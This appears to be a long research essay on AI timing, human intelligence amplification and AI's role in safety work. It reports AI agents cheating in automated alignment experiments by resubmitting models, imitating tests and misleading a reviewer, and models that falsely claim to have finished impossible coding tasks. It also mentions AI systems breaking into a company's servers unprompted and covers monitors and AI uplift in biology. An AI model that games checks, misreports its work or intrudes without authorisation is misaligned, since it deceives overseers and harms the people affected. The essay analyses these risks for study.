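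In a second model, people can wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 ÷ 40), m₁ the rate after success (1 ÷ 1,400), p₀ the present risk that a launch would kill everyone and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best waiting time is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the risk starts at 50 percent, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. At that point the launch would still have about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the formula gives no wait at all.

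This last case has the same transition risk and rate of improvement as the earlier example, in which the best plan was to wait 15 years. The answers differ because Bostrom counts each person's risk of ordinary death, about 2.5 percent a year. Someone trying to minimise existential risk should count only the much smaller chance of a permanent catastrophe.

In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for future work, which "might never get done". In 2003 he showed that, if future generations count, even a very long delay can in theory be best when it lowers existential risk.

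One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote its calculation as vague support for acceleration, even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was isolating one part of ethics and did not claim it was the right view overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, because although Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, he suggests "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing before full deployment.

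Bostrom's reason for pausing late doesn't depend on whose lives count, so it is more useful here than the 97 percent figure. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. He thinks this burst might last weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress. So he often recommends pausing at that point for some months or a few years. It would be better to base the launch date on safety tests than to fix it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and delaying if it keeps failing.

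A late pause requires a system that is safe enough to study, and either a developer with a lead over its competitors or competitors who agree to pause as well. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move research to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computers kept improving in the meantime, AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ended.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examined how much safety research such a plan would need and applied both kinds of risk to AI itself. Every month with a powerful system in use brings some danger, and so does every step to a stronger one. Slowing development adds months of use without removing any steps, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make the systems safer.

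In Gan's example, a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises that development will finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months, at 2.9 months per halving, if they used all the company's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so they have at most 30 months. They can therefore succeed only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the company also needs computing power to build the system.

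At the lowest productivity at which doing safety research first would work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The size of this difference is speculative, because both figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. It is much more certain that delay is only as useful as the safety work people do during it.

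### Why smarter people might speed up AI more than its control

More intelligent researchers could make that safety work more productive. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. Their plan puts human enhancement before superintelligence. It depends on the geniuses working on safety, and if enhancement is available to everyone, we can't assume that the people who use it will do so.

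In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT lists reasons why widely available amplification might speed up AI development more than alignment or regulation. He wrote the list to challenge his own support for amplification. He doesn't believe many of the reasons as he states them, but some give him real pause.

The simplest reason to expect amplified people to work on AI development is money. AI companies pay well, have high status and could deliberately recruit them, while society offers few rewards for work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone. But higher pay in AI development doesn't by itself show that amplification would make things worse. If amplified people chose jobs in the same proportions as today's researchers, both kinds of work would grow by the same percentage. For amplification to make things worse, a larger share of them than of today's researchers would have to choose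 AI development. TsviBT's evidence that they might is that the field has recently grown quickly despite widespread warnings about extinction, so children who grew up with the same warnings and salaries might join it too.

AI developers also get quick feedback, because they can see what current systems fail at, try a change and find out whether it works. TsviBT thinks the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in an actual AGI, so alignment researchers have little to test their ideas on. Consistent with this, Bostrom expects safety work to progress faster once the system exists, but that helps little if the system is already too dangerous to study.

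Finally, AI development is easier to divide among many people than alignment research. One team can improve a training method while another improves the data, and a third can combine the results. TsviBT thinks alignment ideas are more often discoveries about why a whole class of solutions cannot work. Newcomers have to understand most of these limits before they can contribute, and those who don't will often repeat one another's mistakes. A thousand extra researchers might therefore speed up AI development a great deal and alignment only a little.

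This seems to conflict with TsviBT's earlier argument that intelligence matters most when people have only one attempt. If AI developers can learn by trial and error, they should need brilliance less than alignment researchers do. The two arguments are compatible if they concern different kinds of enhancement, and TsviBT makes a similar distinction. A modest gain for millions of people would supply many more competent experimenters, who would mostly help AI development. A large gain for a few exceptional people might help alignment more, because it could produce someone able to solve a problem that no number of ordinary researchers could.

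Even if amplification speeds up work on AGI and alignment equally, alignment may still come too late. Suppose AGI is 10 years away and alignment will take 15. If amplification doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives after 5 years and alignment after 7.5, so alignment is still late. Everyone else also has five fewer years to prepare.

Regulators could fall furthest behind. As TsviBT points out, most of the politicians and voters who would have to support a law are already alive and would gain little from amplification, so persuading them would take as long as before. Suppose that a dangerous AI system and a treaty to control it would each take 10 years. The system needs nine years of thinking and one of construction, while the treaty needs five years of thinking and five of persuasion. If people think twice as fast, the system takes 5.5 years and the treaty 7.5, so the treaty is ready two years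 after the system instead of at the same time.

Which kind of AI research is sped up matters for the same reason. Regulators can find a company that trains AI systems in large data centres, because it needs a lot of electricity and many chips. They would struggle to find a few people looking for a new way to build AI with ordinary computers. TsviBT expects this second kind of research to gain the most from greater intelligence, because it depends mainly on difficult ideas. If those ideas made large data centres unnecessary, a treaty that relied on inspecting them would no longer work.

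TsviBT's case is plausible but unproven, as nobody has measured how much extra ability would speed up either field. It also depends on how society now funds and organises research. A government could offer alignment researchers the salaries that AI companies offer, or start negotiating a treaty before amplified people grow up. Such measures can improve the odds, but amplified people will still choose their own careers. The owner of an AI system has more control, and can quickly assign a thousand copies to safety research or to building the next system.

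## How far human intelligence could be raised, and how soon

People with enhanced intelligence could change the order in which dangers and defences arrive only if the gain in ability were large and came in time. Today's methods give small gains, and the methods that might give large ones have never produced an enhanced person. Most of those would work only on people not yet born.

### Drugs, schooling and healthier childhoods

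The closest real equivalents of the drug in Bostrom's calculation are stimulants such as methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, and modafinil, which keeps people awake. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared such drugs with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. Overall, methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. A gain of 0.21 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

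The two gains would equal about 3 and 2 points on the IQ scale, but the studies tested separate skills rather than IQ. Methylphenidate helped mostly with recall and sustained attention, and modafinil mostly with replacing old information in memory with new. The studies tested people only while the drug was active, so they don't show whether the gains last.

Many users think these drugs work better than they do. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a double-blind trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, in which researchers tested memory, creativity and several other abilities and found no effect. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* concluded that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil were no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

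Schooling has a larger and more lasting effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the study's design. Able children tend to stay at school longer, which could make schooling look more effective than it is, so some studies compared people who reached school-leaving age just before and just after a government raised it. But most people in rich countries already spend more than ten years at school, and another ten might not add as much. Researchers also disagree about whether schooling raises general ability or only the skills needed for the tests.

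Healthier childhoods can produce gains of a similar size. Under *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. Another estimated that falling lead levels had added perhaps 5 points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, but very little since. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post by TsviBT, claimed that one charity could raise IQ by removing lead for less than a dollar a point. TsviBT agreed that this would be an excellent use of money if true, but pointed out that the same lead can be removed only once. Such programmes prevent losses of ability, but cannot take anyone beyond the present human range.

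### Brain implants and other treatments for adults

The implants that *SRG 4* lists relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let paralysed patients communicate and moved robot arms. Later trials have let people who cannot speak produce speech through a computer. All of these implants restore an ability that illness or injury took away, and none has made a healthy person better at solving problems.

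Bostrom doubted that implants would do this. Brain surgery is risky, and a healthy person can already take in information through the eyes and send it out through the hands. A faster connection would help only if the connection were the bottleneck, and he thought the bottleneck was more likely to be the brain's processing. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another would be difficult because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

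Other treatments for adults might include gene therapy or transplants of new brain cells. TsviBT's *FAQ* (2026) on whether amplification would come too late to help with AGI explains why these would also be slow to develop. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent, so researchers would have to experiment. Each experiment might take months or years, and each volunteer would provide only one result. Animal trials could show whether a treatment was safe but not whether it worked, because no test of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. Eight rounds of experiments at three years each would take 24 years. TsviBT says he would probably join a project to amplify adults if it had the resources of the Manhattan Project, but no such project exists.

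### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection for intelligence is already on sale. It has five steps:

1. A woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, and doctors collect them.
2. The clinic fertilises the eggs and lets the embryos grow for a few days.
3. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA.
4. A computer adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants, which gives each embryo a polygenic score.
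5. The parents choose an embryo, usually with other traits in mind as well, and the clinic implants it.

The parents can choose only among the embryos they have, so the gain depends on how much those embryos differ. On average, it is

gain = m × √(v ÷ 2) × 15 IQ points

where v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, and m is the average lead of the best embryo over the average one, in standard deviations. The formula uses half of v because one couple's embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among siblings. The rest lies between families.

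With ten embryos, m is about 1.54. If the score explains 10 percent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × √0.05 × 15, or about 5 points. Estimates of what real scores can do vary widely:

| Predictor | Variance in IQ explained | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier published scores | 4.9 percent | about 3.6 points |
| Best possible score, by a sceptical estimate | about 14 percent (implied by the gain) | 6 points |
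| Herasight's commercial score | about 18 percent (implied by the gain) | about 7 points |
| Upper limit in Branwen's analysis | 33 percent | 9 points |

The first two rows come from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, and the last comes from Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016). The 7 points come from the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, as reported by a reader commenting in the magazine Aporia. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, another company, Heliospect, offered a service that would add 3 to 7 points, depending mostly on the number of embryos.

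Herasight's figure is higher than the sceptical estimate of what any such score could achieve, so at least one of them is wrong. A score can seem more accurate than it is when researchers test it on unrelated people. Parents who carry favourable variants may also provide more books, and researchers may then attribute the books' effect to the variants. Comparing siblings, who grow up in the same home, removes most of this error. A score can also seem less accurate than it is, because short IQ tests contain random errors that no score can predict. Herasight has a commercial interest in a high figure, and independent researchers would need to confirm it in siblings before anyone relied on it.

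Few couples would gain as much as the table suggests. Branwen noted that a typical patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. The best score of 2016 offered a gain of 3 points in theory, but after he allowed for such losses, the gain was 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another. If the same proportion were lost today, Herasight's 7 points would fall to between 0.9 and 1.6. Couples who could afford several rounds of egg collection would do better. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, adds that most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, since they also care about disease.

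Selecting from more embryos would bring diminishing returns. With a score that explains 10 percent of the variance, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 8 points and the best of 1,000 about 11. A hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

Even so, raising the average by a few points can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. In a group whose average was 5 points higher, about 120 people in a million would have an IQ above 160, instead of about 32. But if clinics gave 100,000 children the full 5 points, about 12 of them would be above 160 instead of 3, too few to change the progress of science by numbers alone.

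### Ten generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. They thought its effects could be very large if it were combined with a technology for making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the embryos with the highest genetic scores for intelligence, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would repeat this for several rounds, and only embryos from the last round would become children. Ten generations might take a few years instead of two or three centuries, because the embryos would not have to grow into adults before the next round.

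Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten rounds could raise IQ by up to 130 points. They extrapolated this from a single round, for which they estimated an average gain of 11.5 points. That estimate assumes a predictor that explains half the variance in IQ, far more than any in the table. With a predictor that explained 10 percent, each round would raise IQ by less than half as much.

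The gains would also shrink as selection used up the useful variation. A total of 130 points over ten rounds requires an average of 13 per round. If the first round gave 13 points and each later one gave four fifths as much as the one before, the total would be about 58. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged diminishing returns, which is why they presented 130 as an upper limit.

Another difficulty is that researchers estimate the effects of variants from people in the normal range. A variant that adds a fraction of a point in an average person may add nothing, or cause illness, in someone who already has thousands of others like it. IQ scores also lose their meaning at such heights. On the usual bell curve, the highest scorer among 8 billion people would score about 195, so nobody could calibrate a test for 230. TsviBT, who wants this technology, aims for an expected IQ of about 175 and doubts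 that 220 would be safe.

The method does not yet work in humans. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Branwen guessed in 2016 that it would take more than ten years, perhaps several decades, and that the first embryos might cost between 1 million and 100 million dollars. He also pointed out that such embryos would probably not resemble the original donors, so many parents might refuse them. Restoring the resemblance would lose much of the gain.

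### Editing many genes

Gene editing would not require so many embryos, because a laboratory could change the variants in a single embryo. The theoretical limit is extremely high. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) argues that if N variants affect a trait, editing could shift it by up to √N standard deviations.

This is because a person has a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants that mostly cancel out, and nobody who has ever lived had all the favourable ones. Similarly, someone who tosses 10,000 coins gets 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Turning every coin to heads would give 5,000 more heads than average, which is 100 standard deviations, or √10,000.

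For intelligence, 100 standard deviations of genetic variation would mean a gain of more than 1,000 IQ points. This is a good reason to doubt that the variants' effects keep adding up, rather than a prediction. *From Genotype to Phenotype* supports its case with the longest experiment of its kind, in which breeders select maize for oil content and still make progress. This shows that a population can hold a great deal of unused variation. But breeders grow every generation and discard the plants that do badly, which nobody could do with children.

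The first practical problem is finding the right variants. A variant that does not affect intelligence can still predict it if it lies close to one that does, because parents usually pass on both together. Embryo selection can use either kind, but editing must change the variant that has the effect, and researchers usually do not know which one that is.

Even the variants with the largest known effects would also add only about half a point each, so a gain of 15 points would take at least 30 successful edits. An editing tool can cut the DNA in the wrong place, and getting the tool into the cells can damage them. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, 30 edits would carry a 26 percent chance of such harm and 100 edits a 63 percent chance. Branwen thought in 2016 that laboratories could not safely make more than a few different edits. Scientific societies have since called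 for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos that will become children, which would delay even a safe method.

### When enhanced people could start work

Genetic methods have a further delay that no laboratory can shorten, because the child has to grow up. Allowing one year for treatment and pregnancy, and 15 to 25 years before the child can do useful research, gives the following dates:

| Means | Research still needed | Earliest contribution | Likely size of the gain |
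|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | None | Now | Very small |
| Embryo selection | None | 2042 to 2052 | A few points |
| Iterated embryo selection | At least 10 years | 2052 to 2062 | Possibly tens of points |
| Editing many variants | Unknown | At least 16 years after a safe method | Possibly tens of points |
| Strong treatments for adults | Probably decades | Soon after a working treatment | Unknown |

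These dates are for the first few people, and uptake would probably be slow. Branwen doubted that embryo selection would ever account for more than about 10 percent of American births, because it requires IVF. If a tenth of children gained 5 points each from it, the average across all children would rise by half a point. Surveys in *Iterated embryo selection* found that only 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with public approval of IVF, which rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Selecting for intelligence may prove more divisive than treating infertility, but approval could still rise once there are healthy enhanced children.

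Advanced AI may come much sooner. In July 2026, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, when a child born in 2027 would be five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, but to count as AGI, the AI had to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Even in 2050, the first children from iterated embryo selection would probably still be at school.

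### Why slow methods might still matter

In his *FAQ*, TsviBT accepts that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he argues that people should not be confident that it will. He thinks today's AI systems get most of their ability by imitating human work, and are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and at forming new concepts. AI speeds up programming, but he doesn't think programming is what holds back the most important research. His view has become harder to defend now that AI systems prove theorems nobody had proved before. But a computer can often check a proof, which makes it easier to train AI to prove theorems than to form new concepts.

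His main argument does not require AGI to be likely to arrive late. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The chance that it has still not arrived is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, after 40 years and about 8 percent after 50. If amplified people could make the world safe, doing so in year 40 instead of year 50 would prevent a catastrophe in the 5 percent of cases where AGI would have arrived in between. With a 10 percent yearly chance, the benefit would still be about 1 percentage point.

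The arithmetic is right, and a reduction of 1 percentage point in existential risk would be worth a great deal. But the result depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year, those ten years would be worth about 0.8 points using the Metaculus date and about 8 using the experts' date. The calculation also assumes that AGI would otherwise be fatal, that more funding could speed up amplification by ten years, and that the amplified people would succeed. If they had a 20 percent chance of success, the benefit would be a fifth as large under either forecast. It could disappear if TsviBT's own worry is correct and amplification speeds up AI development more than it speeds up work on controlling AI.

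TsviBT adds that very few people work on amplification, so one more person could make a larger difference there than in AI safety. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord argued similarly for a mixture of projects. Ord thinks governments pay too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon, but he rejects the advice to work only on projects that would produce results quickly. A commenter on *New cause area* called amplification a secondary strategy, suitable as a hedge. The commenter would solve alignment first, then use a safe AI to develop enhancement. That order makes sense if unenhanced people can solve alignment, which TsviBT thinks unlikely.

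A pause in AI development would change the comparison. TsviBT considers a pause a top priority, but asks what people would do with the extra time. If amplification is the only lasting solution, achieving it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

### Halting AI and enhancing the researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares propose using a pause in this way in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments would first shut down frontier AI development. Biologists would then try to make some researchers more intelligent, and those researchers would have years or decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence.

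Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, but they think people at the present level of ability cannot tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold. Unlike chemists, alignment researchers may get only one attempt. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellites confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

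They reject asking AI to solve alignment instead. An AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and those researchers could not check its answer. Enhanced people would be easier to trust because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's, and because they would not need to be millions of times more intelligent.

It is doubtful that greater intelligence would bring the self-knowledge they hope for. Stanovich and West found that several common biases had little to do with cognitive ability, and nobody has studied people beyond Einstein's level. Einstein's success with gravity also does not show that he judged his ideas well in general, since he spent much of his later life on a unified theory that did not work. Still, the plan does not need every enhanced researcher to have good judgement. A few might be enough if the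 others could recognise that those few were right.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people with human motives could still cause trouble. They think the problem would be manageable on three conditions:

- The members of the group are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start.
- Their intelligence increases only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution that gives them good incentives.

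They call it "entirely reasonable" to worry that such a group might seize power, a danger any small and unusually able group would pose. They argue this would still be easier to prevent than a disaster caused by an AI with goals nobody understands.

These conditions fit adults much better than children. An institution could choose a generous 40-year-old scientist and increase her ability in small steps, but no strong treatment for adults exists. Genetic methods offer a clearer route to large gains, but nobody can know whether an embryo will become altruistic. TsviBT proposes to make amplification widely available and hope that some of the people amplified will become wise adults with good values, whom an institution could then recruit. If one in a thousand were suitable, 100,000 amplified adults would include about 100 suitable people.

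Raising ability slowly with genetic methods would mean making a small change in each generation and waiting to see how the children turned out. With three steps of 15 points and 25 years between births, the last children would be born 50 years after the first. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that enhancement will work, but they call it the most promising of several options. They say that people who oppose it can still join them in stopping AI development.

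The halt has to last throughout this period. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies, even if AI less capable than people helped develop the treatments. A worldwide ban with a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 30 percent chance of lasting 40 years.

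## What AI systems have done for and against safety

Genetic methods may take decades to produce one enhanced researcher, but AI systems already do safety research. In July 2026, some of them also broke into a company's servers without anyone telling them to. Researchers can therefore measure some of the benefits and harms of this form of enhancement.

### Uses that could lower the risk

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, 2025) calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argues that certain uses of AI could reduce that risk. It sorts the most promising uses into three groups.

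One group of AI systems helps people predict future developments. A good forecasting system could warn a government about a dangerous technology before anyone builds it. If rival governments trusted the same system, they might also stop arguing about the facts.

Another group of AI systems helps people cooperate. Negotiators often miss agreements that every side would prefer because they run out of time or cannot reveal what they know. An AI system could compare far more possible agreements and handle each side's secrets without passing them on. It might even serve as the inspector that disarmament needs, able to examine a warhead without leaking its design.

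The remaining uses address specific dangers. They include automating alignment research, protecting AI companies from model theft, screening out attempts to make pandemic viruses, and detecting outbreaks early.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect extra effort to bring some profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, because companies will eventually build most of them anyway. They think even that could put a defence in place before the danger it is meant for, because AI abilities now change so quickly. A single developer can also speed up a helpful tool without anyone else's agreement, which is a practical advantage over slowing down a harmful one. The developer can collect training data, reserve computing power or write a test that scores how well a system does the job.

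The essay acknowledges that some of these tools could do harm. Software that helps large groups work together could also help a clique take power and keep it. A tool for making binding commitments could help a state extort others with threats it could not take back.

Helpful tools might also speed up AI development in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that some of them, such as negotiation tools, seem peripheral to core AI progress. This is plausible for negotiation tools but not for automated alignment research, because a system that can run experiments to make a model more honest can probably also run experiments to make one more capable.

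For forecasting and negotiation, the essay offers reasons rather than results. Alignment research now has some results.

### Automated research on known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of correcting ten common faults in small language models. The faults included agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy), making false statements under pressure (deception) and exploiting loopholes in a task instead of doing it (reward hacking). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where Kirchner works. For each fault, the process had five steps:

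1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could read it.

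The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

score = (s − b) ÷ (1 − b)

where b is the model's result before training and s its result afterwards. If a model behaved well in 60 percent of cases before and 80 percent after, the score is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method therefore had to improve the model on every test. It also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

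The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they did not eliminate the faults. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system achieved about 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

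The paper acknowledges that the comparison was unequal. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. The result shows that trial and error can beat a single considered guess, not that the agents had better ideas. However, the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas, so a lack of human guidance doesn't seem to have held them back.

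Another experiment is closer to how AI companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions could differ more in other ways.

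A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results partly answer TsviBT, who argued that AI developers can learn by trial and error while alignment researchers have little to test their ideas on. For at least ten faults, alignment researchers can also work by trial and error, and AI can do much of it for them. But the method works only on faults that somebody has already noticed and written a test for, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They add that some faults may appear only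 after days of independent work, which would make every experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, as TsviBT feared.

### Whether people could check the answer

Sycophancy in a small model is very different from the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raise. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that developers could not train an AI to be good only at alignment, because they have no reliable record of right answers to train it on.

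Supporters of automated research can answer the point about danger by arguing that no single AI has to solve the whole problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe such a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, though they doubt it is safe. Researchers would first confirm that today's agents have no hidden aims. Those agents would then help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help with the next, and so on. If each gap in capability is small, each step may be within the agents' ability. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 resembles one such step.

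The plan depends on a long series of correct judgements. If each handover independently had a 98 percent chance of being safe, ten in a row would have about an 82 percent chance of all being safe. A mistake could also make later ones more likely, since an unsafe system would help judge its successor.

The usual reply about checking is that it can be much easier than finding an answer. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. A mathematician can likewise verify a proof she could never have discovered. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agree that this holds for tasks with a clear standard of success, such as proofs and much computer code. It also holds for some tasks without one, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define what a bus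 looks like.

The reply fails when people make systematic errors in judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many tasks where this happens. The most important is deciding whether an advanced system would behave well if it were able to do serious harm. Nobody can safely test this by giving it that opportunity, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

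Other sciences have relied on poor judgement and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did little damage. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone discovers the error.

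Good individual studies can also add up to a bad conclusion. Suppose researchers start with a 50 percent chance that a system has hidden aims, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption, which would make their results reassuring whether or not the system had hidden aims. The chance then falls only to about 9 percent. AI agents make this problem worse if they are copies of one model, because they are likely to share assumptions.

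If developers train agents by rewarding research that reviewers approve, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Current systems already make false claims when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. People can easily catch this when they know the task is impossible, but they may not know whether an unsolved alignment problem has a solution.

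People can check many parts of an AI's proposal, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in saying that people have no way of checking one. Bowkis and colleagues' narrower claim, that the overall judgement of safety is the part most likely to go wrong unnoticed, is much harder to rebut. Dividing that judgement into smaller questions that people can answer reliably would help, but some of those questions would still be matters of judgement, and somebody would have to combine the answers.

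Researchers could also have agents review work on problems that experts have already solved, with errors hidden in some of it, and count how many errors the agents catch. A poor result would be a strong reason not to let agents judge their successors, though a good one would not prove that they could judge the work of a superintelligence.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The main fear in biology is that AI could give untrained people the skills of experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Participants worked alone,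 in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2 percent (4 people) | 6.6 percent (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

AI made no clear difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The margin of error runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The difference between the groups in growing cells may have been due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group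 than of the internet group reached the step.

AI had a much larger effect on work that people could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and novices using it matched or outperformed experts on several tests. AI made little difference on only one test, which required long written answers about virology.

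In the laboratory, people also had to handle equipment and notice when an experiment was going wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. A lack of manual skill therefore seems to have been a barrier, which is reassuring about people working alone. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the small effect is weak evidence about the risk now.

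Neither study measured protective work, such as designing vaccines or detecting outbreaks. Advice on growing cells could also help vaccine researchers, but they are not novices, so we can't assume they would gain the same amount. These studies therefore cannot show whether AI in biology helps protection or destruction more.

### Finding weaknesses in software

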